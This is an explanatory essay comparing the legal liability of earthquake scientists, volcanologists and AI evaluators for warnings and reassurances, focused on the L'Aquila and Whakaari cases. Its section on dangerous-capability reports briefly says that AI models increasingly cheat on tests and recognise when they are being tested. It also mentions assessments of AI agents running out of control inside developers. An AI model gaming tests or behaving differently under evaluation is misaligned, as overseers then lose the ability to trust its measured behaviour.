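# Legal liability for hazard warnings, from earthquake scientists to AI evaluators

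## Why can a warning put a scientist or an AI evaluator at legal risk?

People who assess hazards and report them to others can end up in court over what they said or left unsaid. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, though higher courts later cleared the scientists. Volcanologists and weather forecasters have also faced legal cases. In the past few years, AI evaluators have begun doing similar work. They test, for example, whether an AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and companies, governments and the public may act on their reports.

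Such a judgment can go wrong in two ways. In a missed warning, harm occurs after the experts gave no warning or gave reassurance. In a false alarm, the experts warn of a harm that does not occur.

Suppose a quarry company owns a rock face above a village and hires a geologist to monitor it. She reports that the face is stable, and a week later it falls on six houses. This is a missed warning, and it harms the people living under the rock. Suppose instead she reports that the face may fall within days, the mayor evacuates the village, and the rock stays in place all summer. This is a false alarm. The hotel loses its summer business, the quarry loses orders, and fewer people may leave the next time she tells them to. With the same instruments, she can make one error less common only by making the other more common. Neither outcome proves that she did bad work. If she correctly puts the chance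 of a fall at one in ten, nothing will happen nine times out of ten.

An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. The victims of a missed warning may be strangers who have never used the model, such as hospital patients after an attacker used it to help shut down the hospital's computers. After a false alarm, the developer (the company that trains the model) loses revenue and its customers wait. False alarms are harder to recognise here than on the rock face, because if the developer adds safeguards in response to a warning and no attack follows, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

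### The law in outline

Criminal liability leads to punishment, which may include prison. The state prosecutes and has to prove its case to a high standard, "beyond reasonable doubt" in English-speaking countries. Civil liability usually means paying money to an injured person or company that sues. In common-law countries (broadly, those whose law descends from England's), the claimant wins by showing that the case is more likely true than not. The same rockfall can lead to both kinds of liability. Countries differ on how careless someone must be before a death becomes a crime. English law requires gross negligence for manslaughter of this kind, while Italian law also punishes ordinary negligence.

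Most civil claims over a bad warning are for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when the law imposes a duty to do so. The claimant must prove four things.

- **Duty.** The geologist must have owed the villagers reasonable care. Her agreement was with the quarry, and common-law courts are slow to make one person responsible for protecting strangers from a danger that somebody else created. Many claims against experts fail here.
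- **Breach.** She must have fallen short of what a competent geologist would have done with the same data on the same day. Being wrong is not enough. Ignoring a gauge that showed a crack widening probably is.
- **Causation.** A proper warning must have been likely to make a difference. If the mayor had already decided to keep everyone at home whatever she wrote, the claim is in trouble.
- **Damage.** The claimant must have suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Death, injury and wrecked houses qualify. The hotel's lost season is what lawyers call pure economic loss, a loss of money that flows from no injury or damage to the claimant's own property, and common-law courts award it far less readily.

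The last element, damage, tends to make a missed warning a greater legal risk than a false alarm. A missed warning usually leads to the kind of damage that courts compensate most readily, while a false alarm usually leads to the kind they compensate least. An expert who worried only about negligence suits would therefore warn too often.

A contract can also create liability for giving a warning. A contract claim requires a broken promise, but generally not carelessness or physical harm. If the geologist promised to keep her measurements confidential and then warns the mayor, the quarry may sue her even if she was right about the rock, though some legal systems excuse disclosures that protect life. A contract can also protect her, for instance by capping what the quarry may recover, but it may not limit claims by the villagers, who never signed it.

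Immunity is a rule that bars a claim even if the defendant was careless. Governments give it to their own agencies and officials much more often than to private experts. If the geologist had worked for a national geological survey, a court might have dismissed the villagers' claim without examining her gauges. Immunity from lawsuits does not necessarily protect anyone from prosecution.

### Who evaluates AI

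The nearest counterpart to the hired geologist is the third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's safety claims. METR, a prominent example, is a nonprofit funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and don't charge it for using them. Developers typically share non-public information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

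Some third-party evaluators now work inside AI developers. A fully embedded evaluator has access like an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

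"Embedded" evaluation covers very different arrangements. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, and it wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR wrote in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

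Other researchers work without the developer's permission, using an ordinary account to see what they can get the model to do. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Researchers who work this way have not signed a confidentiality agreement, but they have usually accepted the product's terms of use, and the developer has promised them nothing in return.

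Governments also employ AI evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Among AI evaluators, their staff are the most similar to geologists at a national survey and the most likely to have some form of immunity.

Developers' own safety teams do most of the evaluation work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its members' internal teams usually assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, while outsiders confirm or supplement the result. In-house staff see more than anyone else, but they work for the company whose launch date is at stake. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

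What an evaluator agrees to examine matters as much as who employs them. An evaluation measures a model's properties, such as how well it answers questions about growing a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor might check whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model that its own staff use, which no test of the model would reveal. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two, where the auditor could eventually rule out deception by the company, not yet feasible.

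The distinction matters for liability because what an expert agreed to do helps determine what she can be blamed for. If the geologist agreed only to test rock samples, the villagers will struggle to hold her responsible for the quarry's habit of blasting after heavy rain. An organisation that announces an "audit" invites people to rely on it for much more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing and verifying is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This makes it hard to judge whether an evaluator breached its duty, since a court normally compares the defendant with competent colleagues, and here the colleagues have no agreed method. The evaluator may escape liability because there was no rule to break, or a judge may make the rule after the disaster.

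### How a dangerous-capability report comes about

A dangerous-capability report assesses whether a model could carry out, or give serious help with, acts that cause large-scale harm. Evaluators first need access to the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents running out of control inside the companies that build them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR protects confidential information at six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by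 codename.

Evaluators often have to test models in a hurry. Some get days where they used to get weeks, and many share a single connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while the developer is still using the model internally.

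Evaluators have to use judgment because test scores alone do not establish a finding. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the case inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because later evidence from elsewhere supported it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If such a catastrophe had followed, the victims' lawyers would have quoted METR's acceptance of the conclusion, and METR's lawyers would have quoted its criticism of the case. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning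 threshold.

The developer reads the draft before publication because outsiders get facts wrong. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct errors without influencing the conclusions. The contract determines what else a developer can do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies had no right to approve the public text, but they decided which non-public facts could go into it. Until they had approved any of those facts, they could leave the project without a public announcement. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

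A company may let an evaluator publish its conclusions but redact much of the supporting evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Transluce may not publish results on OpenAI models that exist only inside the company, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

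AI evaluators have reason to withhold some details, because publishing a working method of getting round a model's safeguards may help to cause the harm they are warning about. A geologist can publish every measurement without making a rockfall more likely. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore argued for openness about aims and methods but for withholding sensitive details on weapons and cyberattacks.

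The report the public reads is therefore partly the developer's work. If a reader is harmed because of a gap in it, a court would have to determine who caused the gap, and why, before deciding whether the evaluator had been careless.

### Who could take the evaluator to court

An expert who knows of a hazard may face legal action from three parties, whether or not she gives a warning. Members of the public who are injured, such as villagers hit by a rockfall or hospital patients, may sue over a warning that never came. The company responsible for the hazard, such as a quarry company or an AI developer, may sue over a warning that did come, for breach of confidence or damage to its reputation. The state may prosecute a geologist over the deaths, or an AI researcher for getting into a computer system without authority. A warning that protects the expert from one of these parties may expose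 her to another. For example, if a geologist telephones the mayor to warn that rock from a quarry could fall on the village, the villagers have little reason to sue her, but the quarry company has plenty.

Legal risk was fairly theoretical for AI evaluators while their work was small and informal. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with AI companies as informal pilots. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to assess risks and investigate incidents. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to decide who those outsiders will be. Industry, state legislatures and the federal government are now proposing a more formal system. The Center for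 Democracy and Technology argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Such a system is appealing largely because other people can rely on the results. Brundage and colleagues want insurers to use audits to price risks, and businesses that adopt AI to cite audits as proof of reasonable care. To argue that an evaluator owed them a duty, a claimant will usually begin by showing that they relied on what the evaluator said and that the evaluator knew they would.

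## Why were the L'Aquila scientists convicted and then acquitted?

Prosecutors in the L'Aquila case also had to prove reliance by showing that each victim had heard reassuring words and stayed indoors because of them. The trial judge accepted this argument against all seven defendants, but the higher courts accepted it against only one, a civil protection official who had told a television interviewer that there was no danger.

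### The tremors, the meeting and the interview

In 1703 an earthquake wrecked L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of Abruzzo, in central Italy. By the spring of 2009 small tremors had been shaking the area for months and were becoming more frequent. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a comparison of the three judgments, reports about fifty in January, at least sixty in February and over a hundred in March. The strongest so far, of magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March.

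Residents heard two conflicting forecasts. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local man whom geologists dismissed as an amateur, measured radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and believed from his readings that a strong earthquake was close. The regional civil protection office announced on 30 March that it expected no further shocks. Neither forecast had a scientific basis. The Civil Protection Department in Rome, the national disaster agency, saw panic spreading and called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for 31 March. Its head, Guido Bertolaso, later testified that he had wanted to calm people and carry out a "media operation".

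Several of the experts belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on disasters. The mayor attended their meeting, according to minutes published by the news site Blitz Quotidiano. The Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) reproduced the statements that prosecutors later used against them. The experts thought an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though they could not rule it out absolutely. They saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a sign that a large one was coming. They also agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes.

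Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, had already told a local station, TV Uno, in an interview that there was no danger. He said the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. This was wrong, since even hundreds of small tremors release only a tiny fraction of a large earthquake's energy. The interview aired after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' conclusion. De Bernardinis did not correct himself at the press conference that evening, and added that, for the moment, he expected nothing stronger than the tremors so far.

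Many families in L'Aquila passed down a custom of going outside after a strong shock in case a stronger one followed. Two shocks struck on the night of 5 April, at 22.48 and 00.39. *Historical decision or dangerous precedent* (Putinei and Queloz, 2014) gives their magnitudes as 3.9 and 3.5. But many people stayed in bed. At 3.32 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 brought down buildings across the city and nearby villages, killing 309 people and injuring about 1,600.

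### Judge Billi's reasoning

The prosecutors charged all seven men with negligent manslaughter over 37 of the deaths and five of the injuries. After 31 hearings, Marco Billi, sitting alone without a jury, convicted them in October 2012 over 29 deaths and four injuries. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. He also barred them from public office for life and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros in damages.

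Billi's 943-page written reasons start from a 1992 civil protection law, which made the Commission responsible for "prediction" and "prevention". At the time, the law defined prediction as studying the causes of disasters and identifying the risks and the places exposed to them, and prevention as limiting the damage. Billi concluded that, because of their positions, the seven men owed the public a careful analysis of the risk. Scotti points out in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that they would have committed no crime by voicing the same opinions at a scientific event.

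The trial judge blamed the defendants for a superficial analysis. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and he did not fault them for failing to order an evacuation. But he thought they had enough information for a better analysis, including the city's seismic history and the known weakness of its buildings. One expert witness testified that the earthquake of 6 April was not exceptional for L'Aquila and fitted the official hazard map of 2004. In the judge's view, each defendant should therefore have shared what he knew about the hazard and the buildings, discussed it with the others, and helped to inform the public without leading people to drop their usual precautions.

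Billi also found that the experts had contradicted themselves by insisting to the public that science cannot predict earthquakes while conveying that no strong one was coming. Science that cannot predict earthquakes cannot rule them out either. This is the best argument in the judgment, and it discredits what De Bernardinis said on television. It counts against the scientists only if they were responsible for his words or had said much the same themselves.

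Billi, the trial judge, held the defendants jointly responsible. Italian law allows several people to commit a crime of negligence together, and he treated the meeting as the work of a single body whose members pooled their knowledge. The defence wanted him to examine each man's fault separately, but he refused.

The judge also classed the defendants' conduct as an act rather than a failure to act, because they had met, analysed and spoken. He therefore did not have to decide whether each man had a special legal obligation to protect the victims, and he could ask what their words had caused instead of guessing what a proper warning might have achieved. This choice matters well beyond Italy because it makes experts easier to prosecute for reassuring the public than for staying silent.

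Many lawyers objected to his distinction between predicting an earthquake and predicting a risk. Even Scotti, who defends the court against the charge of putting science on trial, asks how anyone can predict the risk from an earthquake whose date and magnitude are unknowable. This version of the objection goes too far, because seismologists estimate long-run risk without predicting particular earthquakes, and they use those estimates to make hazard maps. But the hazard map also helps the defence, because Giulio Selvaggi, one of the convicted seismologists, told the appeal court that the experts had shown it on 31 March, with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

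Crispi's more damaging criticism is that Billi appointed no independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist could have concluded from the data available on 31 March. Billi's only benchmark for calling the analysis superficial was therefore his own reading of a vaguely worded law.

### Linking the words to the deaths

Proving carelessness was not enough for manslaughter. For each of the dead, Billi asked three things, relying on relatives and friends as witnesses:

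- What had this person usually done after tremors before 31 March?
- Did the person know what had come out of the meeting?
- What did the person do about tremors after that?

A death met the test if the victim had always gone outside before, had heard the reassurance, and then stayed in bed on the night of 5 April. Eight of the 37 deaths did not meet it. Some of these eight victims had other reasons for staying at home. A better warning would not have saved one elderly woman, who could not spend long outdoors at night. She slept near the door, but her roof fell too fast for her to get out.

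In his interview, De Bernardinis had led people to believe that the tremors would not get stronger, and neither of the two shocks that night was stronger than the one on 30 March. According to the prosecution, shocks that would once have sent people outside instead seemed to confirm what he had said.

The defence replied that adults had freely chosen to stay indoors, and that this choice broke the causal chain between the defendants' statements and the deaths. Billi, the trial judge, answered that the choice was not really free because it rested on incomplete and untrue information. Critics said this confused causation with carelessness. The truth of a statement bears on whether the speaker was careless, but causation depends only on whether the listener took the statement as a good reason to act, so a true statement can be a cause as easily as a false one.

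The earthquake and the weak buildings were causes too, and Billi thought none of the causes would have been enough without the others. The earthquake was normal for the region, and many of the buildings there were known to be fragile because of age, poor materials or design mistakes. The defendants should have taken both into account, so neither relieved them of responsibility.

To explain how information from experts affects behaviour in general, Billi adopted the model of "social representations" presented by the prosecution's anthropologist. According to this model, messages from authoritative institutions shape how people picture a danger and therefore what they do about it. Billi treated the model as a scientific law. In case it was rejected, he added that ordinary experience led to the same conclusion.

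The evidence about individual victims had weaknesses that no theory could fix. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* objects that much of the prosecution's case rested on what other people remembered, years afterwards, about the victims' reasons. These witnesses, who were often bereaved, could describe a victim's habit, but the court needed to know why the victim had broken it on one particular night and whether, had they gone out at 00.39, they would still have been outside almost three hours later. The courts considered these questions for each victim, but for most of them the answers must be unknown.

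### Why the appeal court cleared the scientists

Three appeal judges in L'Aquila gave their verdict on 10 November 2014 and published their reasons early the next year. They cleared the six scientists completely. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths, acquitted him over the other 16 and cut his sentence from six years to two, which they suspended.

The judges held that the gathering of 31 March was an informal meeting of experts because it had not met the legal conditions for an official session of the Major Risks Commission. They therefore assessed what each man had said and done separately, rejecting Billi's finding that everyone was answerable for De Bernardinis.

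The appeal judges then rejected Billi's use of the 1992 law, because its articles on prediction and prevention set out general tasks and contain no rule about how to carry out a scientific assessment. They thought Billi had worked backwards from the disaster to find a rule the defendants had broken. They judged the scientists against the best science available at the time and found that they had done nothing wrong. Nobody had shown that a different assessment of the tremors was possible. The judges also found nothing reassuring in the scientists' opinions on whether short-term earthquake prediction was possible.

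The appeal court then considered what the public had heard. It decided that informing the population was the job of the civil protection authorities, and that the scientists reasonably thought they were talking to those authorities. Only a participant who chose to speak to the public could be at fault for how he did it. De Bernardinis and one of the scientists had given interviews. The scientist had said only that earthquakes were unpredictable, and no witness mentioned his words as a reason for staying at home.

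De Bernardinis had made claims about seismology without being a seismologist and before hearing the experts. The judges thought a careful official would have listened to the experts first and then issued a statement reporting their view. He had also reassured people without grounds, and the judges considered it foreseeable that residents would change their habits as a result.

On causation, the appeal court rejected the anthropological theory because nobody had tested it properly and it had no known rate of error. The judges relied instead on what Italian lawyers call a maxim of experience, a generalisation about how people usually behave. The maxim was that people tend to act on what public authorities tell them, especially when scientists seem to support it. The judges then checked this against each victim's history, looking for evidence that the victim had a settled habit of going outside,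 had encountered De Bernardinis's words directly, and had changed their behaviour because of them. For 16 victims, the judges were not convinced of causation beyond reasonable doubt.

On 20 November 2015, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, upheld these rulings. It rejected appeals by the chief prosecutor and the families against the six acquittals, as INGV, the national geophysics institute, reported, and left De Bernardinis's two-year sentence in place. Its written reasons followed in March 2016 and gave a firmer legal basis for treating reassurance as a cause of death. The judges held that one person can negligently cause another's death by influencing a decision. To convict, a court needs a sound generalisation about how people respond to such influence and proof that the person in question responded that way. Showing that the words were dangerous in the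 abstract is not enough.

### Assessing a risk and telling people about it

In its reasons, the Court of Cassation accused the trial court of trying to put scientific inquiry in a straitjacket. It wrote that inquiry should be entirely free and that a scientist's social responsibility begins when the work becomes public. In *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, Cavallo (2016), a fierce critic of the trial, interprets this passage as a powerful defence of science.

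The ruling protects scientists who argue among themselves in a closed room, but it offers much less protection to those who publish. The court held that a civil protection body informing the public about a danger must be transparent and scientifically correct, and must use language that people can understand and cannot misread. De Bernardinis fell far short of this demanding standard.

Separating analysis from communication protected the L'Aquila scientists because someone else spoke to the public. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, thought the appeal verdict was appropriate because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct. But she told Physics World that seismologists should not feel vindicated, because they have to take responsibility for how their information reaches people. An AI evaluator that publishes its own findings does both the analysis and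 the communication. Under the Italian judges' reasoning, it could be liable for its public summary of a test result but not for its internal debates about that result, though a court in another country need not follow that reasoning.

Causation by reassurance would be harder to prove against an AI evaluator. The victims in L'Aquila had heard De Bernardinis and changed what they did, whereas a hospital patient harmed in an AI-assisted cyberattack has probably never heard of the organisation that tested the model. The reassurance would have to have influenced someone else, such as a developer that released the model because of a favourable report, and a court would have to ask what that developer would have done without the report.

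Some scholars think that even De Bernardinis should have been acquitted. Crispi argues that a manslaughter conviction required the deaths to be foreseeable, and that the appeal judges showed only that De Bernardinis could have foreseen the reassurance. He could not have foreseen the deaths, in Crispi's view, because nobody could predict the earthquake. The judges had replied that a strong shock could not be ruled out, but Crispi does not think this made it foreseeable. However, De Bernardinis did not need to know when an earthquake would come to see that one would endanger people in fragile houses, and the custom of going outside made sense because nobody knew when one would come.

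Crispi also notes that De Bernardinis had said he was speaking as an operations man and not as a scientist, and that the experts had not yet met. But De Bernardinis weakened this defence by claiming in the same interview to be passing on what the scientific community was telling him. A better objection is that it is unclear which of the 13, if any, would have been outside at 3.32 had he said that nobody could tell what was coming.

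### Did Italy jail scientists for failing to predict an earthquake?

No scientist went to prison, because the sentences could not take effect until the appeals were over, and De Bernardinis's final sentence was suspended. None of the three courts thought that the defendants should have predicted the earthquake, and both Billi and the prosecution explicitly rejected the idea. Some early news reports, such as JURIST's *Italy scientists found criminally negligent for understating dangers of earthquake* (2012), correctly stated the ground for the convictions.

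The popular reading persists partly because it contains a fair criticism of Billi. He convicted seismologists over their assessment without establishing what a better one would have looked like. A scientist who read his judgment could reasonably conclude that only a correct assessment would have avoided conviction. But the criticism is of how he applied a standard of careful analysis, and the appeal court corrected his judgment on that ground.

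Many scientists protested, and about 4,000 people signed a petition to Italy's president before the trial. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, said the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion", in an article that Scientific American reprinted after the appeal verdict. Putinei and Queloz expected experts to become guarded and formalistic, or to stop working with governments at all. But they were also somewhat relieved that a court had held senior experts to their responsibilities, because they thought people who accept honours and fees for sitting on official committees should do the work properly.

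The relatives also had a serious case. People in L'Aquila had a simple precaution that meant losing a few hours' sleep. The state sent leading scientists to the city, and within a week some residents had given up the precaution. Billi thought the experts had gone along with Bertolaso's media operation consciously and uncritically. The appeal judges disagreed, noting that the invitation to the experts had not mentioned communication. Scotti, however, describes an agenda that included advice on how to warn the population. If that is right, the scientists had more reason to care about the public message than the appeal judges recognized.

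When the appeal judges announced their verdict, people outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself. They had some reason to be suspicious. Many of the families were also claiming damages from the prime minister's office, and the state's own lawyers had asked the court to acquit the scientists, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. But the prime minister's office remained liable for failing to supervise De Bernardinis. One of the families' lawyers complained that the court had made De Bernardinis the only scapegoat. Billi told an interviewer in 2016 that he would write the same judgment a thousand times.

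Bertolaso ordered the meeting, so he was the obvious person to prosecute if it was a media operation. The local prosecutors asked twice to drop the case against him, but the chief prosecutor's office took it over and sought a three-year sentence. A judge acquitted him in September 2016, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2016).

Later civil cases went badly for some of the families. In 2024 an appeal court upheld a ruling that the prime minister's office was not to blame for the deaths of seven students, and ordered their relatives to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). The judges found that the students had stayed indoors through their own incautious choice, not because anyone had reassured them. In a separate case over 24 deaths in one building, a judge reduced the compensation on the grounds that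 the victims should have left after the two earlier shocks.

These rulings are uncomfortable to read beside De Bernardinis's conviction, because one court punished an official for words that had kept people indoors, while others faulted victims for staying there. The rulings are legally consistent, because it must be proved for each victim that reassurance caused them to stay, and courts can therefore reach different conclusions about two neighbours who both stayed in bed. The families of the seven students also lost in a civil court, where they needed less proof than a prosecutor does. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reported that the civil judges also said the evidence had refuted, or at least not confirmed, the theory that the experts other than De Bernardinis had set out to calm the population.

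### Earlier prosecutions

Italian courts had been judging people's failure to foresee natural disasters for decades before the L'Aquila trial, though scientists were alarmed to see leading seismologists tried over their advice and considered it unprecedented. Crispi traces how the courts steadily loosened the test for what a defendant had to foresee. After the Vajont disaster of 1963, in which a landslide fell into a reservoir and sent a wave over the dam, the Court of Cassation required only that the general kind of event be foreseeable. After the mudslides at Sarno in 1998, it extended this to an event at the extreme limit of what might happen. Billi went further and asked only whether the defendants could have foreseen a risk. The appeal court stopped this loosening for the scientists, but in Crispi's view it made the same mistake with De Bernardinis.

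A Swiss case resembles the work of a hired evaluator more closely. In the 1980s the ceiling of an indoor swimming pool in the town of Uster collapsed and killed 12 people. An engineer had told the town, first orally and then in writing, that the roof had been checked and was flawless, but he had left out relevant facts that he himself had established. According to Putinei and Queloz, Switzerland's Federal Court treated his report as an act rather than an omission, as Billi later treated the meeting in L'Aquila. But the appeal judges in L'Aquila did not find that the seismologists had withheld facts as the engineer had.

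## Can volcanologists be held liable for an alert level?

No court in New Zealand or Japan has yet made a monitoring agency pay for choosing the wrong alert level. In 2022 a Japanese court found that officials had carelessly left Mount Ontake at the lowest level, but a higher court overturned that finding. In New Zealand, GNS Science, the state-owned institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, was prosecuted after an eruption killed 22 people on the island of Whakaari, also called White Island. It pleaded guilty in 2023. Like the engineer in Uster, GNS was prosecuted over information it had failed to pass on, and its offence did not concern the alert level it had published.

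### How an alert level works

An alert level is a published grade of a volcano's current state or of the response it calls for. New Zealand grades the volcano's state, from 0 for no unrest to 5 for a major eruption. The High Court of New Zealand explained in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025) that GNS staff met every week to review their measurements and observations, set the level and, if necessary, issue a bulletin. No level carries an order to stay away or is explicitly linked to a forecast, although a rise from 1 to 2 implies that an eruption has become more likely.

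Levels 3, 4 and 5 are for eruptions already under way, so level 2 is the highest for a volcano that is not erupting. GNS correctly raised Whakaari to level 2 on 18 November 2019. Three weeks later, on 9 December, the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island.

A low alert level can be correct even when a volcano is dangerous to visit. Whakaari is so active that its alert level never drops below 1, and it was at level 1 when it erupted at 9.50 pm on 27 April 2016. A surge of hot gas, ash and rock covered 95 per cent of the tourist trail, which was empty because it was night. GNS estimated that anyone caught in such a surge had a 95 per cent chance of dying.

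A single alert level cannot describe everybody's risk, because it reflects the volcano's state and not how long people spend there. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an eruption in any given hour is one in 50,000, and that an eruption kills nearly everyone on the crater floor. A tourist who visits for an hour might reasonably accept that risk. A guide who spends 1,000 hours a year there runs a risk of about one in 50 every year. If tourists are on the island for 2,000 hours a year, the chance that an eruption catches some group is about one in 25 a year.

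Japan's regulations tie each alert level more closely to what people should do to protect themselves. At Ontake, a rise from level 1 to level 2 would have put the area near the crater off limits, according to The Japan Times (2017). An official who picks a level in Japan is therefore much closer to deciding where hikers may go, which gives bereaved families a better argument that the level caused a death.

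### Who could have kept tourists off Whakaari?

At Whakaari, the decision to land belonged mainly to the tour companies. According to the regional emergency management group's response plan, the companies assessed the risk every day and would take advice from GNS on the state of the volcano. If the group thought the danger too great, it preferred to reach an agreement with the companies. Failing that, it could approach the island's owners, put up warning signs or, as a last resort, seek an emergency declaration, which lasted seven days unless renewed.

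The workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, did not think it could judge the volcano either. After the 2016 eruption, one of its officials wrote that it was challenging for a regulator to determine a volcano's risk at any given time. The official added that if GNS stopped sending its own workers to the island, the island would not necessarily be unsafe for tourists, who did different things there and probably had different evacuation arrangements. This argument is strange because the scientists were better trained than the tourists and understood the danger better.

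After the 2019 eruption, WorkSafe charged 13 defendants, including GNS, the tour companies, the national emergency agency and the island's owners. Six had their charges dismissed, six pleaded guilty, and the owners' company was convicted after a trial. The largest tour company, White Island Tours, had brought 19 of the 22 people who died and employed two of the others. WorkSafe New Zealand (2023) announced that the company had admitted not fully informing tourists of the risks before taking them to the island.

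### What GNS admitted

WorkSafe brought its broader charge against GNS under a section of the Health and Safety at Work Act that requires a business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people at risk. On WorkSafe's approach, "other people" might have included tourists who relied on what GNS published. The District Court dismissed this charge in 2022, so GNS never stood trial over how well it had warned the public.

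In the weeks before the eruption, GNS published bulletins as well as an alert level. The bulletins warned that eruptive activity was more likely than normal, but also said that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. If there had been a trial, a prosecutor following the reasoning used to convict De Bernardinis after the L'Aquila earthquake would have focused on that reassurance and ignored the alert level.

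The charge GNS admitted in May 2023 concerned the contract helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to Whakaari. The pilots had to wait on the island during the fieldwork in case the scientists needed to escape. Under the Act, GNS owed them the same protection it owed its own employees, as RNZ reported in *GNS Science pleads guilty to Whakaari / White Island charges* (2023).

Before each trip, GNS assessed the risk to its staff in detail and, where necessary, marked out zones they should not enter. Judge Evangelos Thomas wrote in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (District Court of New Zealand, 2024) that these assessments went far beyond the public alert levels and bulletins. But GNS had no formal process for sharing them with the pilots. Scientists and pilots talked informally before or during trips, in what they called tailgate meetings. GNS said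 some pilots had received the full information this way, but accepted that on other occasions they probably had not. Nobody had kept records, so the court could not tell how often the pilots had not received it.

Thomas called this a systemic failure. It affected every contractor who flew GNS staff to the island during the period covered by the charge, including on 25 trips in 2019, and a formal process would have been simple and cheap. But the pilots visited regularly, and their companies ran tours to Whakaari and had their own legal duty to assess the risk. GNS could assume the companies were doing so, although it knew their assessments were probably less detailed than its own.

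After a near miss at another volcano in 2012, consultants recommended separate risk assessments for helicopter pilots, but GNS decided that it did not need them for Whakaari. WorkSafe wanted this to count against GNS. The judge refused because he thought the consultants' report mattered only if GNS had needed a reminder to consider the pilots' safety, and he saw no evidence that it had needed one. This is an odd reason for leniency, because an institute that had been aware of the issue all along had less excuse for relying on conversations beside a helicopter to deal with it.

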